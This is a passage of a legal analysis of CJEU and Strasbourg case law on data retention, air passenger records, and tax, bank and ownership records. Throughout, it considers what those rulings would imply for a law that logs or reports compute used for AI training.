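- An independent body must regularly audit its computer system, checking both the safeguards against abuse and how reliably the system detects possible offences.
- It must respect the EU's data protection rules for law enforcement, which include a person's right to see and correct the data held about them.

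The German law that failed in 2022 also had strict security rules, such as encryption and isolated storage, but these mainly kept unauthorised people away from the data. Watertight separation is also meant to prevent the provider's own systems from combining the records, so a law could meet the German security standard and still fail the separation requirement.

### When a court must approve access

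The Conseil d'État had warned that reviewing each of Hadopi's requests in advance would be almost unworkable. The CJEU held that a court or independent body must review access beforehand only if there is a risk of serious interference. If the stored data are kept in watertight separation, Hadopi can usually obtain a name and send the two warnings without anyone else's approval.

When Hadopi considers referring a repeat infringer to the prosecutor, however, a court or independent body must first approve linking the person's name to the titles of the files they shared. By then Hadopi may know several of those files, and linking their titles to a name could reveal sensitive facts, such as the sexual orientation of someone who shared a dozen films about gay relationships, or the HIV status of someone who shared several guides to living with the virus. Software can assist, but a human must make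 the decision, because it involves weighing the investigation against the person's privacy.

As Robinson explains, the outcome then depends on the suspected offence. If the link would allow precise conclusions about the person's private life, the reviewer should permit it for counterfeiting, which a country may treat as serious crime, but must refuse it for gross negligence. This gives lawmakers a reason to reclassify minor offences as serious. A separate judgment on the same day, *Bolzano*, limits their ability to do so. Italy had allowed access to phone records for any offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, including the theft of a mobile phone or a bicycle. The CJEU held that a country may not count manifestly minor offences as serious, and that national courts must be able to refuse access in such cases.

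The judges were stricter than Szpunar, who had seen no need for prior review at any stage. According to eucrim, the German Bar Association still complained that court approval would become the exception. EDRi argues that police now have an incentive to describe a request as harmless to avoid review. It also points out that police who want to identify an internet user generally already know what the user did online. In most investigations, learning the user's name therefore links it to that activity at once, as in Hadopi's final stage. On this reading, prior review would remain common outside copyright cases, but the CJEU has not confirmed it.

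### How much the 2024 judgment changed

Lawyers disagree about the importance of the judgment. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that some see it as a reversal of the case law, others as a refinement, and others as a ruling about one unusual system with limited value as a precedent. La Quadrature du Net said the CJEU had "validated the end of online anonymity". heise online's *Data Retention* reports that the Commission and most member states think the judgment made data retention possible again.

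The academics Maurer and Tuchtfeld argue that the judges gave too little weight to the severity of the interference and to milder alternatives. Rojszczak, also an academic, thinks the judges underestimated how well authorities can combine data and draw inferences. Joachim Herrmann, Bavaria's interior minister, defends the judgment and says that a quick freeze is not a workable substitute for storing IP addresses.

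Robinson points out that the CJEU requires storage that prevents precise conclusions, but never makes clear who might draw them. Separate stores should help against a curious employee or a hacker at the internet provider. They help less against the police, who can add what they already know to whatever the provider sends them. Protection against the police then depends mainly on the rules on access, although the CJEU held in earlier cases that such rules cannot make up for excessive storage.

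Separation also protects people only if providers carry it out, and EDRi doubts that current systems meet the standard. Many countries already let police obtain stored IP addresses for any crime, contrary to the 2020 ruling, and EDRi fears that they will treat the 2024 judgment as approval and ignore its conditions. González Vidal and Mildebrath, however, see a later Conseil d'État ruling on France's anti-piracy system as a sign of convergence with the CJEU's standards.

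The German government's bill on storing IP addresses went to parliament in June 2026 (Nicolas, *Bundesregierung*, 2026), and the German Pirate Party was still urging parliament to reject it in mid-November (Piratenpartei, *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht*, 2026). The government also wants providers to store some port numbers, which help distinguish customers who share an IP address. Europol, Eurojust and a Commission expert group support storing these numbers, but EDRi warns that doing so could make the interference serious.

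### The Belgian case

The next test is *Académie Fiscale*, the pending challenge to Belgium's 2022 retention law. Belgium's Constitutional Court sent questions to the CJEU in October 2024. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-661/24, Académie Fiscale and Others* (2025) lists a bar association and two human rights leagues among the parties. The disputed rules concern data that companies keep to combat fraud, security breaches and malicious use of their networks.

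In his opinion of 3 September 2026, Szpunar argues that the 2024 reasoning could apply to every regime for retaining traffic and location data. A country could then order general retention for any purpose in the ePrivacy Directive, including fighting crime. According to the CJEU's press release, he would allow this only if, for the whole retention period, companies kept the categories of data genuinely separate and prevented anyone from using them together, so that nobody could draw precise conclusions about users' private lives. The retention would also have to stay within what is strictly necessary.

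He nevertheless proposes that the Belgian law should fail. It authorises companies to keep a very broad set of traffic and location data without requiring them to separate it. It also leaves too much to the companies, which in some circumstances may choose the data they consider necessary and extend the retention period. A customer could not tell from the law what her phone company was storing about her, or for how long. In Szpunar's view, the law is therefore neither clear enough nor proportionate.

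The Belgian court also asked whether it could temporarily keep an unlawful law in force so that the authorities could continue using data already collected. Szpunar would refuse, as the CJEU did in 2020. Only the CJEU can limit the period to which a ruling applies, and only in exceptional cases.

The judges began deliberating in September and do not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. The Belgian law does not require stored data to be separated, so they could reject the law without deciding whether separation would have made it lawful.

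### The Advocate General's practical reasons

Szpunar's main complaint is that the present rules are hard to apply. According to Berthélémy and Lund, he argues that companies now have to maintain a separate set of data for each purpose. For example, a phone company might have to store the same call record twice, under a national security order and under a targeted order for serious crime. Each extra copy gives hackers and dishonest staff another opportunity to get at the data. France and Denmark have made the problem worse by keeping their national security orders in force almost permanently.

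He also thinks that the aim of fighting crime should not by itself rule out general retention. Governments and the Commission have argued this since the first data retention case, but the CJEU has repeatedly disagreed.

The best argument for his proposal is probably that the existing ban protects people less than it appears to. In France, companies already store everyone's traffic and location data because of the security threat. In Belgium, according to Berthélémy and Lund, the supposedly targeted zones cover almost the entire country. A law that openly allowed general retention but enforced real separation might leave people in those countries better protected than they are now.

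But that would depend on governments respecting the new conditions when they have not respected the old ones. Berthélémy and Lund blame the confusion on the exceptions the CJEU has added since 2020. They accept that the case law could be simpler, but object that Szpunar would simplify it by lowering the standard of privacy.

### Does separation work for more revealing data?

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, had rejected such an extension before Szpunar proposed it. González Vidal and Mildebrath report its view that the 2024 reasoning on IP addresses cannot justify wider retention of more revealing data, such as traffic and location data. The Board would support a common EU law on retention if that law strictly followed the case law.

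The Board's distinction is persuasive. A list of the IP addresses assigned to a customer reveals little until someone connects it to other information, but a phone's location history is revealing even on its own. The place where the phone spends most nights is probably its owner's home, and the same file would show regular visits to a clinic or a mosque. Removing the owner's name would not help much, because the home address would often identify the owner. To meet Szpunar's condition, a company might have to break up each phone's history as well as separate it from other data.

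Keeping the categories of data separate would make them much less useful to the police. Hadopi needs only the name behind an IP address, but a detective investigating a murder usually wants to know where the suspect's phone was and whom it called, which requires combining categories. If the law let police combine the data after obtaining them, separation would protect mainly against misuse during storage. If the law forbade combining them, the government would have trouble explaining why companies should store the data at all. The same dilemma could arise with a compute log.

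Szpunar called his 2023 proposal a "necessary and limited development" of the case law. Robinson, writing before the Belgian opinion, thought the resulting judgment was arguably a narrow precedent because it depended on so many details of the French system. But he warned that it could hasten the "death by a thousand cuts" of the principle that retention must be the exception. Extending the judgment to all traffic and location data would be hard to describe as a limited development, and would largely confirm his fear.

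### The Commission's planned law

In June 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced that it would assess the impact of new EU rules on data retention, and said that 85 per cent of criminal investigations rely on electronic evidence. This figure covers all electronic evidence, so it does not show how many investigations need compulsory retention.

The Commission planned to complete the assessment by March 2026 and suggested that a proposal could follow by the end of June. In July 2026, González Vidal and Mildebrath reported that the Commission had not published the results and that a law had become less certain because at least one influential government had reservations. Berthélémy and Lund still referred to a plan on 20 November, and the Commission does not appear to have made a proposal since.

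Its scope is also unsettled. TechRadar's *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* (2025) reports that a Council document of November 2025 listed messaging apps, cloud storage and virtual private networks (VPNs, which hide a user's IP address) as possible targets. The companies that store customers' files often rent out chips too, though the two services are different. Microsoft has asked for retention duties to cover only basic subscriber information and traffic data that providers already hold. It also argues that small firms and providers that serve other businesses may need exemptions. Those exemptions could leave out much of the market for AI chips.

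Most governments want data retained for about one year, and for no less than six months. They also want to remove retention for national security from the scope of EU law. This would reverse an important part of the 2020 ruling and could place permanent schemes like the French one outside the Charter. Mildebrath and González Vidal caution that the attempt might not fully succeed, since the Strasbourg court could still review such schemes and the CJEU might do so under the EU's free movement rules. A similar dispute was a major obstacle in negotiations to replace the ePrivacy Directive with a regulation, a proposal the Commission has since withdrawn.

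## Air passenger records: limits on bulk screening and on data-sharing treaties

The Court of Justice has been more willing to let governments collect records about everyone who flies than about everyone who uses a phone. In 2017 it accepted in principle that airlines could send every passenger's details to Canada, but blocked the treaty that provided for this. In 2022 it upheld an EU law under which European governments screen everyone who flies into or out of the EU, but it set much tighter conditions for flights inside the EU, even though the records are the same.

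### What the EU directive collects

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR). It contains the passenger's name, travel dates, route, and contact, payment and baggage details, and it links people who travel on the same booking. *The grand gala of PNR litigations*, a case note on the 2022 judgment, also mentions the seat, frequent flyer status and special requests, such as a type of meal or help with a health problem. One booking shows fairly little, but several years of bookings could show whom a person travels with, how much they can afford and where their relatives live.

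The PNR Directive of 2016 requires airlines to send these records to a national authority called a *passenger information unit*, which analyses them. The duty covers every flight between the EU and a non-EU country, and a government may extend it to flights between EU countries. The units may use the records only against terrorism and serious crime. Under the directive's text, they keep every record for five years but after six months mask the details that directly identify the passenger.

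Belgium's version of the law also covered trains, buses and ships within the EU. In July 2017 the Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains asked the Constitutional Court to annul it. Belgian law allows an association to do this without finding an individual victim, as *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* explains. The Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the EU Court of Justice.

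In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice upheld the directive, although it called the interference "undeniably serious" because the directive sets up surveillance that is "continuous, untargeted and systematic" (paragraph 111).

### Databases and preset criteria

Before passengers arrive or depart, the unit's computers check all of them in two ways.

One check compares the records with what the directive calls "relevant databases", a term that might have included intelligence files or commercial data. The CJEU allowed only databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have issued an alert about, such as a wanted person or a stolen passport (paragraph 188). With a wider range of databases, a government could have built a detailed profile of people solely because they intended to fly (paragraph 184).

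The other check looks for suspicious patterns among people who are not on any list. For example, a unit might search for travellers who pay in cash, just before departure, for a route that drug couriers often use. The search criteria must single out people whom an official could reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime, and must take account of facts that point to innocence as well as guilt. They may not rely on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or health. Even a neutrally worded criterion is unlawful if it puts people with one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage (paragraph 197). The Court was less careful about discrimination in the Irish phone case two months earlier, when it treated crime rates as unconnected with any discriminatory factor.

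The directive also requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". The CJEU concluded that a unit may not use a self-learning system, which can change its criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review (paragraph 194). It was also concerned that it might be impossible to tell why such a system had picked out a passenger, in which case an official could not properly check the match and the passenger could not effectively challenge it in court (paragraph 195).

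This wording does not obviously rule out a model that engineers train once and then leave unchanged, though the concern about opacity would apply to that model too. The point could matter for compute monitoring, because the software that distinguishes AI training from other work also learns from examples. Even if a compute law did not contain the word "pre-determined", a cloud customer flagged by such software could make the same complaint about opacity, because the right to an effective remedy comes from Article 47 of the Charter.

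### False matches and human review

The automated checks are often wrong, partly because they use unverified data. The judgment cites European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, when human review found that at least five out of six people flagged by the systems were false matches (paragraph 106).

The error rate the CJEU cited is the share of alerts that were wrong, so it does not measure how many innocent passengers set one off. If a system flagged 60 people out of a million, at least 50 of them would be false matches at that rate, but 999,940 passengers would have triggered no alert.

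The judges held that the errors limited the system's suitability without making it unsuitable, since it had already identified some passengers who posed a risk (paragraph 123). They made its suitability depend on proper human checks:

- An official must review each match individually, using clear and objective criteria, before the unit sends it to the police or another authority.
- The unit must drop a match if the review finds no grounds for reasonable suspicion, or if the result appears discriminatory.
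- The authorities may not take a decision that significantly affects someone on the strength of the automated result alone.
- The person affected must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work. A court that hears a challenge must be able to examine the criteria themselves.

On strict necessity, the CJEU treated false matches as a problem for governments to reduce, and required them to update the criteria regularly in the light of experience (paragraph 201). It did not ask how many correct matches would justify screening everybody. The court had been similarly undemanding in 2017, when it accepted that screening was suitable partly because it had led to 178 arrests among 28 million people who flew between the EU and Canada in a year, or about one arrest for every 157,000 travellers.

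By analogy, a court might uphold a search of compute logs for split-up training runs even if most of its alerts were wrong, provided that a person checked each alert before anybody acted on it. The high error rate would still be a reason to keep the search narrow.

### How a narrow reading saved the directive

If the wording of an EU law has more than one possible meaning, the CJEU prefers the one that makes the law valid (paragraph 86). It applied this principle to much of the PNR Directive. For instance, the heading "general remarks" could have let airlines pass on almost anything their staff had typed. The Court limited the heading to the items listed in brackets after it, which concern children travelling alone.

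The Court was equally strict about the crimes that could justify using the data. The directive defines serious crime as any listed offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Because a high maximum can also apply to fairly minor conduct, each country must make sure it does not use the system against ordinary crime (paragraphs 151 and 152).

The offence must also have an objective link with air travel, even if only an indirect one. Hijacking a plane and smuggling drugs on one both have a direct link. Murder usually has no link, but it has an indirect one if the killer flies abroad to escape arrest (paragraph 156). A similar rule for a compute log might let the authorities use it against unlicensed training but not against a cloud customer who had evaded tax.

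A government may screen every passenger on flights inside the EU only during a terrorist threat, and only under the same conditions as the 2020 exception for national security, including a time limit and binding review (paragraphs 171 and 172). Without such a threat, it may screen only particular routes, travel patterns or airports, and it must have specific indications that justify the choice. If traffickers regularly used one route between Lisbon and Brussels, Belgium could screen that route but not every flight from Portugal. The same limits apply to trains, buses and ships.

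The CJEU also cut the period for storing everyone's records to six months. After that, a unit may keep only the records of passengers about whom it has objective evidence of a risk, such as a match that an official has confirmed, and it may keep those for the full five years (paragraphs 255 to 260). Under the original rule, anyone who flew more than once every five years could have been in the database permanently. Masking did not solve this, because the authorities could still obtain the full record.

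Six months is still a long time by the standards of the phone cases. In September 2022, three months after this judgment, the same Court rejected Germany's phone law even though it limited storage to ten weeks.

If the police want a passenger's record after the flight, a court or independent body must normally approve the request first, even during the six months. The passenger information unit cannot give this approval itself, because it is too close to the police (paragraph 245).

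Commentators disagree about whether the court was still interpreting the directive. Irion (2022) called her analysis *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*, while another commentary is titled *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. The second description seems closer on storage, since the directive's text sets a period of five years for everyone and the law now sets six months for most people. A traveller who read only the directive would be badly misled about her rights, which is in tension with the requirement that a limit on privacy have a clear basis in law. In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), EDRi objected to the result rather than the method, regretting that the directive had survived at all.

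The CJEU struck down the Data Retention Directive in 2014 instead of interpreting it narrowly, most likely because that law plainly covered everyone and let national governments set the rules on access, whereas the PNR Directive already contained limits that the judges could tighten.

### The agreement with Canada

Several of these limits first appeared in the Canadian case. In 2014, the EU and Canada signed an agreement under which airlines would send passenger records to the Canadian border agency. Before the EU concluded the agreement, the European Parliament asked the CJEU whether it was lawful.

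Article 218(11) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Parliament, the Council, the Commission or any member state ask the Court of Justice for its opinion on an agreement that the EU plans to conclude. The Court explained in *Opinion 1/15* (2017) that the aim is to avoid the serious difficulties, for the EU and its partners, that would follow if the judges found a treaty unlawful after it had taken effect (paragraph 69). Such an opinion is a ruling by the judges, whereas an Advocate General's opinion is only advice. If the Court's opinion is negative, the EU cannot conclude the agreement as drafted.

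According to Verfassungsblog's *Data Protection, Data Transfers, and International Agreements* (2017), this was the first time the CJEU had tested a draft international agreement against the Charter. It accepted that Canada could receive and screen the records of all passengers, but found that much of the draft went too far. The Court of Justice made these demands, among others:

- **Transfer.** The agreement had to specify exactly which data airlines would send. Three of its 19 headings were too vague, including one for free text. It also had to exclude sensitive data, such as information about religion or health, because fighting terrorism and serious crime was not a sufficient reason to send them (paragraph 165).
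- **Onward disclosure.** The draft let Canada decide for itself whether another country protected data well enough to receive them. The CJEU required either an equivalent agreement between the EU and that country or a Commission decision that its protection was adequate (paragraph 214). Otherwise a record could pass through Canada to a government that the EU would not have sent it to directly.
- **Retention after departure.** Canada could keep the records of people who had left only if there was objective evidence that they might pose a risk. The draft allowed five years for everyone.
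- **Oversight.** An independent authority had to supervise Canada's use of the data. The draft would have permitted a body that took instructions from another authority (paragraph 230).

Canada checks visitors when they arrive and usually again when they leave. The judges reasoned that if these checks find nothing, Canada has no reason to think those visitors more dangerous than people who have never been there, whose records it does not hold (paragraph 204). The Council and the Commission argued that investigations into international crime networks take years, but the judges held that this did not justify storing everyone's data after they leave.

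After the ruling on Canada, Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, expected that opponents might also go to court over the EU's deals to share passenger and bank records with the United States (Corder, 2017, *EU court*).

A treaty on compute monitoring could go through the same procedure if the EU itself planned to join. If the treaty sent logs about identifiable people to a foreign government or an international authority, the recipient would have to protect them to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. That would be a serious obstacle for a plan like MIRI's, in which the United States and China would each verify the other's compliance. Negotiators could reduce the problem by sending only each site's total computing capacity, with no customer names.

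### Why blanket collection survived here

The CJEU's rules on flight records cannot be fully explained by the fact that these records reveal less than phone records. The court did note that flight records concern only certain aspects of private life and do not give a full overview of it (paragraph 120 of the 2022 judgment). But it used this point to show that the directive left the essence of the right intact, and it still called the interference serious. The difference also does not explain the rule for flights inside the EU. A booking from Brussels to Rome reveals as much as one from Brussels to Tunis, but a government may normally collect the Rome booking only if it has selected that route, while it may collect the Tunis booking without doing so.

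Another explanation is that screening works only if it covers everyone. Its purpose is to find people whom the authorities do not already suspect, and a criminal could avoid it if some groups were exempt. The judges accepted this argument in both passenger cases. But this argument, too, applies equally to flights inside the EU. It also resembles Ireland's unsuccessful argument that the police cannot know in advance whose phone records they will need.

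Border control explains the pattern better. In the Canadian case, several governments argued that the scheme was closer to border and airport security checks than to the storage of phone data, and the CJEU largely agreed. Everyone who enters or leaves Canada must go through border control, so checking every passenger's record is part of a check they already face (paragraph 188 of the Opinion). This would explain why the link ended when the passenger left Canada, and why screening faces stricter limits on flights inside the EU, where countries have abolished routine border controls.

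Even this explanation is incomplete. In 2022 the CJEU held that governments may not use data collected under the PNR Directive to improve border controls or combat illegal immigration (paragraph 288), so the border justifies a check whose legal purpose is to fight crime. The explanation also does not show why a unit may keep an unsuspicious passenger's record for six months, long after she has left the airport. The judges said investigators needed time to search for unknown suspects, a reason they would not accept for phone records.

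The border also helps explain the contrast with *Privacy International*. In both cases the state received everyone's records in bulk, and the CJEU described the passenger units' access as "general and full". But the British agencies received records of daily communication unconnected to any checkpoint. A government wanting a central database of compute logs could cite the passenger judgment to show that the Court does not reject every bulk transfer, but it would have to identify something comparable to a border.

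Renting chips has no obvious equivalent to checks at an external border. A researcher in Milan who uses a data centre in Frankfurt crosses no such border, and states have no long-established practice of checking everyone who buys computation. She is more like a passenger flying from Milan to Frankfurt. If that comparison holds, a government could log everyone's use only during a genuine terrorist threat, or perhaps another threat to national security. Otherwise, it would have to use objective criteria to choose which computing to monitor.

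The CJEU derived its rule for flights inside the EU by reading the PNR Directive in the light of Articles 7, 8 and 52(1) of the Charter, without relying on the ePrivacy Directive. A government might argue that the telecoms ban depends on the ePrivacy Directive, which probably does not cover compute, but the passenger cases weaken that argument.

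## Tax and ownership records: how far companies are protected

Phone and passenger records are mainly about people, but most customers who rent thousands of chips are companies. The Charter protects a company's data much less than a person's, and the Convention gives states more room to inspect a business than a home. Companies still have some protection, and European judges have set its limits largely in disputes about tax, competition and company ownership, where states have long demanded business records.

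### Companies under the Charter

Volker und Markus Schecke GbR, a farming partnership in Hesse, Germany, received EU agricultural subsidies. EU rules required each country to publish every recipient's name, municipality and subsidy on a searchable website. The partnership and another farmer went to court to keep their details off it. They argued that subsidies made up 30 to 70 per cent of recipients' income, so readers could infer what they earned.

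In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), the CJEU held that a company or other "legal person" can rely on Articles 7 and 8 against being identified in this way only if its official name identifies one or more people (paragraph 53). The partnership met this condition because its name included its partners' names. A cloud customer called Anna Keller Robotics would also meet it, but one called Northern Robotics would not, even if Anna Keller were its only employee.

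The people who work for a company, however, keep their own rights. The Court held that it was irrelevant that the published data concerned professional activities (paragraph 59). If a compute log recorded which engineer started each job and when, the engineer could rely on the Charter even where her employer could not. A log that recorded only the company's account and chips would mostly avoid this problem.

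The CJEU declared the publication rules invalid for natural persons but upheld them for legal persons, according to New Law Journal's *Volker und Markus Schecke GbR and another v Land Hessen* (2010). The partnership was named after people, but this did little to help it. The judges reasoned that companies already have heavier duties to publish information about themselves, and that checking whether each company's name includes a person's name would place an unreasonable burden on the authorities.

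A company with an impersonal name can rely on an older principle. In *Hoechst* (1989), the CJEU held that EU law protects any person, "whether natural or legal", against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention by public authorities in their private activities. It applied this principle in *État luxembourgeois v B* (2020), after Luxembourg ordered a company to hand over information for a Spanish tax investigation. Luxembourg law did not let the company challenge the order, and the CJEU held that the company must be able to do so in court. A cloud firm ordered to hand over a customer's records could probably rely on this ruling. The customer might have to wait to challenge the order, since the Court did not require Luxembourg to give the taxpayer under investigation a direct right of challenge.

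### Offices and servers under the Convention

The Strasbourg court gives companies broader protection, because it reads "home" and "correspondence" in Article 8 of the Convention to include business premises and business data. It first extended "home" to a company's premises in *Société Colas Est and Others v. France* (2002). In November 1985, French inspectors had raided 56 companies on the same day, looking for evidence that road builders were rigging bids for public contracts, and had seized several thousand documents without a judge's approval.

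The judges accepted that France had a good reason for a large, simultaneous operation, since the companies might otherwise have destroyed evidence. But the inspectors alone decided whether to inspect, how often, for how long and on what scale. The judges found the raids disproportionate because the inspectors also had no warrant and no police officer was present, even if a state may interfere more with a company's premises than with an individual's (paragraph 49).

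The Strasbourg registry's *Guide on Business and Human Rights* (2026) cites a French case in which a veterinary inspector entered a pigsty to count the pigs. The court held that a pigsty could not be a home, even in the professional sense. A government might argue that an unstaffed server hall is closer to a pigsty than to an office, at least if its inspector only counts the chips. The argument would be weaker if the inspector copied data from the servers, because the court also protects data stored on them.

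The case closest to cloud computing is *Bernh Larsen Holding AS and Others v. Norway* (2013). Three companies shared a server, which one of them owned and the other two rented space on. In 2004 the tax authority, which was auditing one of the tenants, ordered a copy of everything on the server to examine at its own office. The copy included the other companies' files and employees' private emails.

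The court held that the order interfered with all three companies' rights because it placed them under a legal duty to give access (paragraph 106), even though the officials had not carried out a search and could not use force to enforce it. None of the employees had complained, but the court took account of the companies' legitimate interest in protecting their staff's privacy.

The judges still found no violation, by five votes to two. Norwegian law limited the tax authority to material relevant to tax. When two of the companies complained, officials sealed the copy and kept it sealed for most of the dispute. The companies could send a representative to the opening, and the authority had to delete the copy after its review. The judges also held the companies partly responsible because they had mixed their files on the server, which made the files hard to separate.

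The two dissenting judges thought that the law did not define precisely enough when officials could copy a whole server, and that the safeguards were inadequate. Their objection about precision had some merit, because the Norwegian provision dated from before electronic archives were common and referred to on-site inspection and review.

The judgment would probably be less useful to an authority that wanted to copy a cloud firm's entire system. Under the Norwegian rules that the court relied on, if companies share an archive but keep their parts clearly separate, officials may look only at the part belonging to the company they are auditing (paragraph 132). Commercial cloud firms normally keep their customers' data apart, so an audit of one customer would be a poor reason to copy the others' records.

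A tax or competition authority does not always need a judge's prior approval. According to the registry's guide, a sufficiently thorough court review afterwards can make up for its absence. In *BRD – Groupe Société Générale S.A. v. Romania* (2025), such a review was enough to justify the competition authority's unannounced inspection of a bank. The same bank won its complaint about computers seized in a criminal investigation of its employees, because no court had meaningfully reviewed the seizure and the investigation had lasted too long.

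Foreign companies can use these rights too. The guide cites Rambus, a US company that brought a complaint against Germany. A US cloud firm with a data centre in Frankfurt could therefore challenge a German inspection in Strasbourg once it had exhausted its remedies in the German courts.

### Why Italy's tax inspections failed

Between 2018 and 2022, Italian tax officials and the Revenue Police inspected businesses, most of them around Foggia in the south. They asked for accounts, invoices and "any other relevant" documents, and in one case copied the data on a company's server. The businesses had to cooperate. If they withheld a document, they could be fined and could not use it later in their defence.

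In *Italgomme Pneumatici S.r.l. and Others v. Italy* (2025), the Strasbourg court ruled unanimously that the inspections violated Article 8. It accepted that tax audits need wide powers at an early stage, that they intrude less than criminal searches, and that states have more latitude with companies than with individuals. Italy lost at the first step of the test, because its law was not good enough to count as law for the purposes of the Convention:

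- **Reasons.** The local head of the tax office or the Revenue Police authorised each inspection. Italy's highest ordinary court, the Court of Cassation, had held that the authorisation did not have to give reasons. Several of them cited only an "autonomous initiative" by the Revenue Police.
- **Scope.** Inspectors could take any document they considered relevant, including documents from years they were not auditing. They did not have to state in advance what they expected to find.
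- **Review.** A business could challenge an inspection in the tax courts only if it led to a tax demand, which might arrive years later. The government gave no relevant example of a successful challenge in the civil courts. An official called the Taxpayer's Guarantor could only make recommendations.

The government had pointed to guidelines for selecting businesses by their type, size and risk of evasion. The court was willing to accept that such criteria might be enough if they bound the authorities (paragraph 112), but in Italy an inspection that ignored them was still lawful. The court was also concerned that, without public information about which businesses were inspected, officials could claim to follow the criteria while choosing as they liked.

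By analogy, a law that let inspectors enter any data centre they considered interesting would probably fail, even if they behaved sensibly. A law that limited inspections by data centre size would have a better chance, but inspectors would still have to give reasons that a court could check. The Strasbourg court told Italy that a business should be able to obtain a quick and binding review before the audit ends (paragraph 149).

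The European Court of Human Rights repeated its *Italgomme* ruling in December 2025 in a group of eight cases, which Law and Pluralism's *Agrisud 2014 s.r.l. semplificata and Others v. Italy* (2025) summarises. Italy had changed its law by then, but Rovagnati (2025) argues in *Osservazioni in tema di adeguamento alla sentenza "Italgomme" della Corte EDU* that the change does not bring Italian law into line with the judgment.

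### Bank records and other disputes in 2026

A bank's customer records resemble a cloud firm's more closely than a company's own accounts do, because a bank, like a cloud firm, holds them about other people. In *Ferrieri and Bonassisa v. Italy* (2026), the Italian tax authority obtained two people's bank records directly from their banks. Its requests covered one year of transactions for Matteo Ferrieri and two for Ornella Bonassisa, an accountant.

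The Strasbourg court delivered its judgment on 8 January, and the judgment became final on 11 May. The court again found that Italian law gave the authorities unlimited discretion and provided no effective review. Internal circulars had told officials to concentrate on cases such as spending power that far exceeded declared income. But the Court of Cassation had held that an authorisation did not need to state reasons and that officials did not have to notify the taxpayer of it.

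According to the registry's guide, the judges held that purely financial information, such as bank records, does not merit enhanced protection because it contains no intimate details, and that states therefore have broad discretion. Italy still lost because even broad discretion requires clear limits and a review. A court might well treat a record of rented chips the same way, allowing considerable access but requiring clear limits and a review.

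Tax Justice Network's *The European Court of Human Rights has upheld the weaponisation of privacy* (2026) criticises the ruling for preventing the authorities from seeing local bank data. The campaign group fairly points out that officials had not asked for medical records or private messages. But it overstates the effect, because the judges told Italy to specify when officials may see bank data and to provide a review, so the state can still use such data. The court also found no violation in *G.S.B. v. Switzerland* (2015), where Switzerland gave a man's bank details to the US tax authorities under an agreement between the two countries.

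Norway's courts have extended the reach of tax audits. In *The Norwegian Supreme Court clarifies when the tax administration may access personal mobile phones*, two lawyers, Raa and Matre, describe a decision published in April 2026. A committee of the Supreme Court held, by two votes to one, that auditors may sometimes copy and review a person's own phone if it probably contains business information. The phone in this case belonged to a man who managed one company and chaired two others. In small companies, business and personal records may be on the same device, so a rule designed for companies can expose an individual's private information.

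### Reporting duties triggered by listed features

Some laws require a report only when an activity has certain features. DAC6, a 2018 amendment to the EU's rules on tax cooperation, requires advisers to report cross-border tax arrangements that have at least one listed *hallmark*. One hallmark is a fee that depends on how much tax the client saves. Another is an arrangement that may prevent authorities from learning about a foreign bank account. Some hallmarks, including the fee hallmark, count only if a tax advantage is a main benefit of the arrangement.

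The adviser has 30 days to report the client's identity and a summary of the arrangement, and national tax authorities share the information with one another. The arrangement need not be illegal. Governments want to learn of new schemes early enough to close the loopholes behind them.

The directive let countries exempt lawyers from reporting to protect professional secrecy, but an exempt lawyer had to tell the other advisers involved that they must report. In *Orde van Vlaamse Balies* (2022), the CJEU struck down this duty where the other adviser was not the lawyer's client. The other adviser would learn from the notice that a client had consulted the lawyer about the scheme and that the lawyer thought it reportable. The adviser's report would then give the lawyer's name to the tax authority.

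The Court held that Article 7 of the Charter protects the confidentiality of both the existence and the content of legal advice. The interference was not strictly necessary, because the accountant already had his own duty to report and could not rely on a lawyer to remind him of it. The lawyer could still inform her own client.

The judges upheld the rest of the scheme in *Belgian Association of Tax Lawyers* (2024). The challengers argued that the hallmarks and other terms were too vague, and that the law unjustifiably required reports on lawful arrangements that were not mainly about tax. The judges found the terms clear enough for professional advisers to apply. They accepted that reporting interferes with private life, since having to disclose a lawful arrangement may deter people from using it, but considered this proportionate to the aim of preventing tax avoidance and evasion. They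 also limited the 2022 ruling to lawyers, so countries could still require other advisers with a duty of secrecy to notify their colleagues.

Both rulings help assess a duty to report large training runs. A state may demand information about lawful conduct if it defines which features trigger a report and what the report must contain. A second report that only repeats the first is harder to justify. A cloud firm's report on a developer might escape that objection if the authorities used it to check the developer's own figures, a check that the lawyer's letter did not provide.

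Lawyers won another case in 2024, in a ruling that Tax Justice Network also criticises. At Spain's request, Luxembourg had ordered a law firm to provide information about a client. The CJEU held that Luxembourg's law breached the essence of Article 7 because it removed almost all tax advice from professional secrecy. In the phone data rulings, by contrast, the Court found that even keeping records about the whole population did not breach that essence. Legal secrecy is therefore one of the few areas where a business record can have stronger protection than a phone record. A compute log would seldom raise the issue unless it identified which clients a law firm was using the chips for.

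### Ownership registers

Companies can hide who owns them, so EU law requires each country to keep a register of *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control a company. A 2018 directive against money laundering let any member of the public see at least an owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality and country of residence, and the size and nature of the holding.

In *WM and Sovim* (2022), the CJEU struck down the EU rule that gave the public access to information about companies' beneficial owners. WM, who was involved in running a property company, had argued that publication exposed him and his family to risks such as kidnapping and blackmail. The Court called the interference with owners' privacy serious because an unlimited number of people could build a picture of someone's wealth and investments. Once they had copied the data, the owner could do little to stop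 them from passing it on.

The CJEU accepted that preventing money laundering was an important enough aim, but considered it primarily a task for public authorities and for businesses, such as banks, that must check their customers. Under an earlier version of the law, anyone else had to show a "legitimate interest" to see the data. The European Commission argued that this term had proved hard to define. The court held that this difficulty did not justify opening the registers to everybody, and noted that journalists and organisations working against money laundering have a legitimate interest.

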